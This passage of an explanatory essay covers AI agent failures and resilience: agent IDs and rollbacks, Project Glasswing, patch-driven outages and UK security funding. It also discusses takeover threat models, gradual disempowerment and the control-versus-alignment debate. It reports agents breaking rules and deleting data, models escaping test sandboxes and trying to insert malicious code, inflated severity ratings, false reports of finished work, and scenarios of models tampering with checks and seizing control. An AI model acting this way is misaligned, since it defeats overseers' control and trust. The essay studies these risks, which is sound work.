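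The same measures would have helped against a thief who had stolen the key, although the thief could have copied the customer records before deleting them. A better model would also have helped. When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it listed the rules it had broken, so it had the information it needed to stop and ask. Crane thinks written rules are only advice to a model, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce them.

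Deletion is easier to recover from because people notice it at once. Suppose instead that an agent enters the wrong return date for one booking in 200, and nobody notices for six weeks. If the company keeps daily backups for 30 days, they all contain wrong dates. Even if it had an older copy, restoring it would erase six weeks of correct bookings. To reverse only the agent's mistakes, the company needs a record of which changes the agent made.

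### Identifying agents and undoing their actions

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems for keeping such records and acting on them. The systems would link agents' actions to whoever is responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and their proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras.

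Identity binding links an agent to a verified person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The name could be available only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, called an instance, and can carry certificates that state, for example, which tools the instance may use. Instances need separate IDs because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. If 40 agents update the same booking system and one is faulty, IDs in the log would let the company find every change it made.

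IDs are weaker against attackers, who can use an agent without one or strip the label from its output. Chan and colleagues suggest that certification could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, just as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. This works only if most honest agents have certificates, because otherwise a website that turned away uncertified agents would lose much of its business.

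A rollback undoes an agent's action. Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks, and tools that let a person step in while an agent is working, are useful immediately even if few others adopt them, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. They say this could be a reason for organisations with few resources to start with tools that don't need wide adoption, though they take no position on what should come first.

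A rollback can't undo an email that someone has read, though a system could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. Someone also has to decide when to allow a rollback, since a customer who regrets a purchase could blame the agent to get it reversed. Rollbacks and backups also help only once someone notices the error.

### Project Glasswing

Limited permissions and rollbacks restrict what a faulty agent or a thief can do with access. Project Glasswing is meant to stop attackers from getting access at all. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, giving selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its partners. More than 40 other organisations received access.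 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The model was very good at finding software flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic reported on May 22 that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

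Fixing flaws took much longer in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the May update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used a related Anthropic product on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change the code themselves instead of waiting for volunteers.

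By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and 629 of these (about 12%) had patches, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower rate of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 counts only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. The 37,966 findings include many that Anthropic has not yet reported to anyone, partly because people have to review them first.

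The backlog is long even by the better figure. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches in early September. Maintainers therefore added about 200 patches in two months, while the model produced nearly 12,000 new findings. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years.

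Many of the reported bugs may not need a patch. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low in severity, according to VulnCheck. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity suspects that Claude lacked expert instructions on how to judge severity. Whatever the cause, Claude's ratings were too high, and unpaid people spent hours checking the reports. Since October, projects have been able to sign up for AI reports that no person has reviewed, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. This gets reports out faster but leaves all the checking to the maintainers.

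VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject, counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, only two of which attackers have used. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But Project Glasswing aims to fix flaws before attackers use them, so a low number could also mean success. Outsiders can't tell which, because partners such as Microsoft don't have to publish what they find and fix in their own software. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* to how much the public had to take on trust. Anthropic says that publishing details before a patch is widely installed would help attackers.

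Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water, healthcare and communications were underrepresented among the first partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from these industries. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, at least 500 times as many as the roughly 200 partners. In October it opened a broader programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. A small clinic is unlikely to have a security team, so it benefits mainly from its suppliers' patches, and only if it installs them.

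### The outages of November 2026

Installing a patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) list a series of failures within a week:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
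| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | US flights, grounded for more than four hours | A fault in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | Its app store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance, and later patching |

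Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, made the clearest link to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and authorities urged everyone to update. Clayton said the patching that followed caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this was what happened at the NSA.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents had not caused its outage. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) gives a second-hand account that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were behind recent outages. JPMorgan has publicly mentioned only a bug. So there is good evidence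 that hurried patching caused one of these outages, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

Organisations hurry to install patches because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before its release. Google has reported that hackers use AI to find flaws this way, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

If AI makes breaches more likely, installing a patch without testing it can become the cheaper choice. Suppose installing a patch immediately has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million outage, an expected loss of $100,000. Testing it for a week first would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $25,000. If attackers have a 0.2% chance of causing a $10 million breach during that week, waiting adds $20,000, so testing is cheaper at $45,000 in total. If AI raises the chance of a breach to 1%, waiting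 adds $100,000. Testing then has a total expected loss of $125,000, so it is cheaper to install the patch immediately and accept more outages.

Installing a patch on a few machines first can reduce both risks, because a fault affects only those machines and the others get the patch within days. It wouldn't catch every fault. Machines had been receiving Microsoft's fix since the summer before it failed.

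Companies can also invest in spare systems and faster testing, but these seem to earn nothing until something breaks. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that boards overlook reliability and patching for this kind of reason.

### What is Britain paying for?

The UK government announced four AI security programmes on October 24, 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the amounts:

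| Programme | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medicines and other countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI models and developing technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in important computer systems |
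| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Defending against cyberattacks with AI agents |

They total £415 million, about two-thirds of the plan's AI spending, which EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) calculates at £621 million.

Biology receives 40% of the security money and is also one of the main areas for the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants. Biological surveillance looks for pathogens in people or the environment, and vaccines protect people who are exposed to them. Neither helps when an AI agent skips a test or invents a citation. The spending may well be justified, because a pandemic could kill millions of people, but it should not count as protection against everyday AI misbehaviour.

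The £130 million for the two cyber programmes is mostly for stopping attackers. The AI Security Institute's work is more relevant to diffuse misalignment, but much of it is on the models themselves, so only part of it counts as spending on resilience. None of the four programmes is mainly for catching bad AI work in ordinary jobs.

Some cheaper plans may be more relevant. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says officials are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. They are also considering how organisations could report near misses. If PocketOS had recovered its database within minutes, customers might never have heard about the deletion, but other companies with the same kind of key could still have learned from it.

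### Defences that depend on AI

AI runs many of these defences. The UK's Cyber Shield will use AI agents, and two government AI pilots have already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in official systems. The new biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

This creates a risk that access will stop. Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in the same announcement that Britain can't rely entirely on technology from overseas. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both, but a defence that another government can cut off needs a fallback.

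A defensive agent can also misbehave in the same small ways as any other agent. Suppose a flaw appears in three places in a program, and an agent fixes one and reports the flaw closed. The security team then takes the flaw off its list, which is worse than leaving it on, because nobody is watching the other two places. A second AI that reviews the patch may miss them for the same reason the first did. Training agents to report their work honestly would therefore improve these defences too.

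The simplest measures in the PocketOS case avoid this dependence. A limited key, a separate backup and a 48-hour delay need no AI, and they work the same way whichever model sends the command.

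## Can many small failures add up to a catastrophe that society cannot absorb?

Many small failures can be very expensive without threatening society, provided people repair the damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose AI systems add 1,000 hidden faults a month to a country's software, records and research, and people find and fix 10% of the existing faults each month. The total levels off at 10,000, because people are then fixing as many faults as the AI systems add. But if people have time to fix at most 900 a month, the total keeps growing.

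Small failures can lead to catastrophe if they weaken people's ability to repair them, or if too many happen at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of minor disruptions that weakens resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

Small failures could add up to a catastrophe in at least four ways. AI could spoil the research meant to make later systems safe, learn to tamper with the checks on its own work, weaken the institutions that oversee it, or fail in many places at once. Each requires several things to go wrong in sequence, so people can prevent it by stopping whichever step is easiest to stop.

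### Sloppy safety research

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says the best current plan for dealing with misalignment depends on AI doing large parts of safety research, probably in a rush, and then taking over nearly all of it. The plan could fail in five steps:

1. Developers give AI most of their safety research because people can't keep up.
2. The AI produces work that looks better than it is.
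3. Neither human experts nor AI reviewers notice.
4. Developers use the flawed methods to train a much more capable system, or to decide that it is safe.
5. The new system is dangerous in a way the methods miss.

The plan relies on each generation of AI making the next one better aligned, which Greenblatt calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first generation's methods contain 100 flaws. After five generations, 33 flaws remain if each generation passes on 20% fewer than it inherited, but there are 249 if each passes on 20% more. The outcome depends on open-ended research that is hard to check, which is where Greenblatt finds current models' misbehaviour worst.

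He calls the outcome he expects "Slopolis". It is one of five imaginary places he uses to describe how AI might turn out:

| Place | What AI is like there | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Slopolis | Even very capable AI does poor work that looks good, wherever results are hard to check | Probably, but they might struggle to fix it |
| Hackistan | AI often cheats blatantly, in increasingly sophisticated ways | Often, but only afterwards |
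| Schemeria | AI has long-term goals of its own | Yes, because they have caught it acting on them |
| Lurkville | AI schemes but is waiting for its chance | No, it looks like Easyland |
| Easyland | AI mostly behaves as intended | Only if they know AI is too weak to hide its scheming |

At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt thought Hackistan was the likely outcome. By April 2026, he thought Slopolis was more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research. He expects that before then, models will begin to reason or store memories in a form people can't read, which would make him worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville.

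Slopolis would slow safety research more than capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, safety researchers get 30% as much done before each new level of capability as they would have without AI.

Better alignment might not be enough to prevent these failures. Greenblatt says an AI's poor work could come mostly from a lack of ability, and the AI might not know that the work is poor. An honest AI could then recommend a safety method that doesn't work.

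The fourth step is the weakest, because developers don't have to rely on research that nobody can judge. They could wait until they have good tests of how AI performs on such work. Greenblatt thinks these tests will be difficult to build. He also thinks companies are biased against noticing the problem, and that rapid progress may leave them little time to solve it.

Most public defences, such as courts, backups and customers' tests, would come too late because they only take effect once a system is in use. Outside researchers could intervene earlier by trying to reproduce safety results before developers rely on them. But they would need access to the models, and would find the hardest results as difficult to judge as the developers do.

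### From looking successful to taking control

Suppose a company trains a customer service agent to minimise complaints over the next 30 days. The agent can do this by solving customers' problems or by making the complaint form hard to find. If the company discovers the trick and starts counting complaints over a year, training will favour whatever keeps the count low for a year, which could include changing the records.

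An appendix to Greenblatt's post, written mostly by Alex Mallen, explains how companies could make apparent-success-seeking much more dangerous by training models on long, real-world tasks. In this scenario, the models come to pursue success over longer periods and on a larger scale. They learn to tamper with whatever determines their scores, including evidence that people will look at much later. If they become capable enough, the most reliable way to keep their scores high may be to take control away from people.

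The post draws on two older scenarios. In Ajeya Cotra's scenario, AI trained on human feedback learns to pursue high ratings instead of good work, and eventually seizes control of the ratings by force. In the other, by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, companies train AI to produce results that look good on measures people understand. The measures gradually stop reflecting what people want, and the systems that monitor AI become corrupted before AI takes over.

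Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives reasons people might lose track of what is happening. AI systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their field than any person. People now have to understand a field quite well to use AI in it, but AI could take over that job too. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the handover of work to AI. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from taking it back.

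The most doubtful step is the change from a narrow motive to a long-term one. A model that aims only for a high score on its current task would gain little from a takeover. Greenblatt doesn't think the misbehaviour he sees comes from coherent goals, and says it has not been arbitrarily extreme.

Developers have a lot of influence over this step, because they decide whether to train models on customers' real tasks. Such training rewards misbehaviour that nobody catches. It also interferes with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to cheat elsewhere. This works less well on records of real tasks, because the model did them without that instruction.

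Resilience can help early on. For example, an agent can't hide a failure by editing a log it has no permission to change. Later, AI systems target the checks. Developers could train AI systems to report one another, but Greenblatt and Mallen warn that people might get many alarms and still be unable to fix the problem. They also describe a less direct danger, in which a model helps another AI or a person that it expects to take power from the developers and reward it.

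### Institutions that no longer need people

A catastrophe could also happen without any cheating. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

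AI could gradually remove institutions' dependence on people. Organisations that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't. People then earn a smaller share of income and have less power as workers, consumers and taxpayers, so institutions have less reason to serve them. Companies that benefit use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the change. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions.

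Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so it has to listen to the strikers. If taxes on AI companies later provide 95% of its revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 5% of it.

The loss might be hard to see at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people stay wealthy while their share of economic power shrinks, and a harsher one in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

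Kulveit and colleagues point out that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent either outcome. An honest agent can replace a striking worker as well as a dishonest one can, so this is a serious objection to relying on model-level fixes alone. Diffuse misalignment could still make things worse. If agents oversell their work, organisations may replace people too soon, and discover faults in the agents' work after the people who could have fixed them have left or lost the skill. Faults that become obvious early would instead slow the replacement.

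People might resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out political movements, conflict, and people changing their minds about a technology as they see its effects. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people can decide whether to walk through.

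Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but doubt it would succeed. A country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, and the companies that profit from AI can pay to influence the debate. Jedlička shows that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but doesn't show that resistance would work. He also expects fear of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

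Public resistance is still the weakest link, and it depends on resilience. But the institutions people would use to resist, such as courts, elections and regulators, are losing their reasons to respond to the public. Rules that reserve certain decisions for people, or give them an income that doesn't depend on wages, would be much easier to pass while governments still need workers and taxpayers.

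### Many systems failing at once

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a more sudden catastrophe. Society comes to depend on automated systems for essential work. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then puts them in conditions unlike those they were trained for. A few fail, which makes conditions stranger for the rest. More then fail, and people no longer know how to manage without them.

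In Christiano's version, some of the systems also learned to seek influence because it helped them do well in training. They behave well while people can still punish or replace them, and misbehave once people can no longer recover. But diffuse misalignment could cause a similar collapse even if no system seeks influence. If many systems share a bad habit, such as reporting that a backup works without testing it, one emergency could expose the fault everywhere.

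Suppose AI runs five essential services, and each is down on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all five will be down on the same day about once in 27 million years. Now suppose that a shock every ten years has an 80% chance of knocking out each service. All five then fail together about once every 30 years. If manual fallbacks cut the 80% to 40%, this happens about once every thousand years.

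Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to layers of protection against misaligned AI. Shared dependence is therefore the greatest weakness, and organisations can become more resilient by using different models, keeping some systems separate, and practising working by hand. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on AI.

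People may not prepare for a large AI failure until something frightens them. Christiano warns that if they deal well with small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one that persuades them to prepare. Good everyday checks could therefore make society less ready for a disaster. Reports of near misses could provide some of the warning that a medium-sized failure would have given.

### Could defences keep pace with the strongest AI?

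In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that July. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted and answered the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

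Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new abilities while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if AI can cure ageing by 2029, it should also be able to protect people in buildings from disease. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 others would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

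Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it, and people could have a personal AI that warns them of manipulation, even if it is slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them. He doesn't expect an easy victory, but thinks an AI might be deterred from attacking if it had a good chance of failing even partially.

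He says this works only if local authorities, rather than the leading AI, control physical security. The leading AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control what everyone reads and hears.

Kokotajlo doubts that these conditions would hold, because the companies with the best AI would also build most of the defences. A misaligned AI could visibly fund many defensive projects while neglecting the few that might stop it. He thinks even defenders with well-aligned AI would probably lose if they were six months behind. In his view, it may be acceptable for weaker AI systems to be misaligned, but the most powerful ones must not be.

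Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, was more hopeful because he thought a six-month lead might not matter if building factories and weapons took years. He also suggested that people could ask human experts for their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AI had left out the best ones. Lukas Finnveden replied that several misaligned AI systems might cooperate against people, even if different companies had built them.

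Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than this suggests. Buterin still supports alignment research and slowing the development of superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo accepts that defences would have a better chance if progress were slower and that relying on a single dominant AI would be dangerous.

The discussion is about AI that deliberately works against people, but who builds the defences also matters for diffuse misalignment. In it, the researcher Abram Demski notes that AI could stop a defence from working by building a poor version. An AI that only tried to make its work look good might also build a poor version. If it installed air sensors across a country and falsely reported that all of them worked, people might not find out until an epidemic.

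### Can outside control work without alignment?

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience depends on control, meaning measures such as monitoring and limited permissions that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts control as an important but mainly early-stage measure.

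In its reply, the AI Futures Project borrows computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a strong password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. Even spy agencies, which have good security, need to know that their staff are loyal. The AI Futures Project thinks people will similarly need to know that a superintelligent AI is on their side. It adds that people have no defence if the AI systems on both sides of a conflict are misaligned.

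The group also disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's view that institutions will adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. The group expects adoption to be fastest inside AI companies, which know how to use the technology and face little regulation.

Kapoor and Narayanan declined to answer the reply point by point, writing in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that it "mostly talks past us". They think control without alignment is possible and not particularly hard. AI has its effects when people use it, so people can place limits outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving itself. They also said they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as for catastrophes.

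In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that it must not be the only defence, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They still disagreed about AI that can do virtually everything people can. Kokotajlo's side expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and so considers alignment essential.

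The dispute is mostly about how capable AI will become, and how soon. An agent that skips a test is far less capable than an adversary like Mossad, and ordinary checks can catch it. But in 2025, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented an unreleased Claude model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

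### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The public doesn't have access to the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful models can be safely released, and that some want to keep future models for internal use while others want the companies to stop training new ones. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it.

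These accounts are anonymous, and the people most worried may be the most willing to talk. But there is public evidence that companies rely on models they don't release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used a system called Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and data generation, and had no plans to release it.

Keeping a model internal prevents most misuse and limits how many tasks it does. It also removes many of the checks that might reveal a fault, including public users, who helped expose GPT-4o's flattery within days. If an internal model writes flawed safety research or training data, the flaws could spread to later models that the public uses.

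Outsiders are not fully protected from a model while it is being tested, and their first contact with it may be an attack. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Fortune (2026) reports. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In one, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

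Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. Public defences can reduce the damage if a model escapes, but only developers, or auditors with access to their laboratories, can check the work a model does inside those laboratories.

### Would people have time to correct course?

The best reason for optimism is that most failures so far have been visible and survivable, and companies have responded to them. After the escapes in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added safeguards. A source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face had started a wider change in how the labs thought about building more powerful models safely. OpenAI then delayed GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

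But the response was uneven. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down, but Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. The failures that prompted action were also far more dramatic than a misleading research summary.

Some failures could stay hard to recognise even when their effects are widespread. *What failure looks like* describes a world in which AI keeps improving whatever people measure, while the measures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. Most people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, so people might never all agree to change course.

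Correction also has to be fast enough. Suppose a flaw in a company's safety methods takes six months to appear and another three to fix. If the company trains a much more capable model once a year, it can correct the methods before the next one. If it trains one every four months, it will have built two more models using the flawed methods before the fix is ready.
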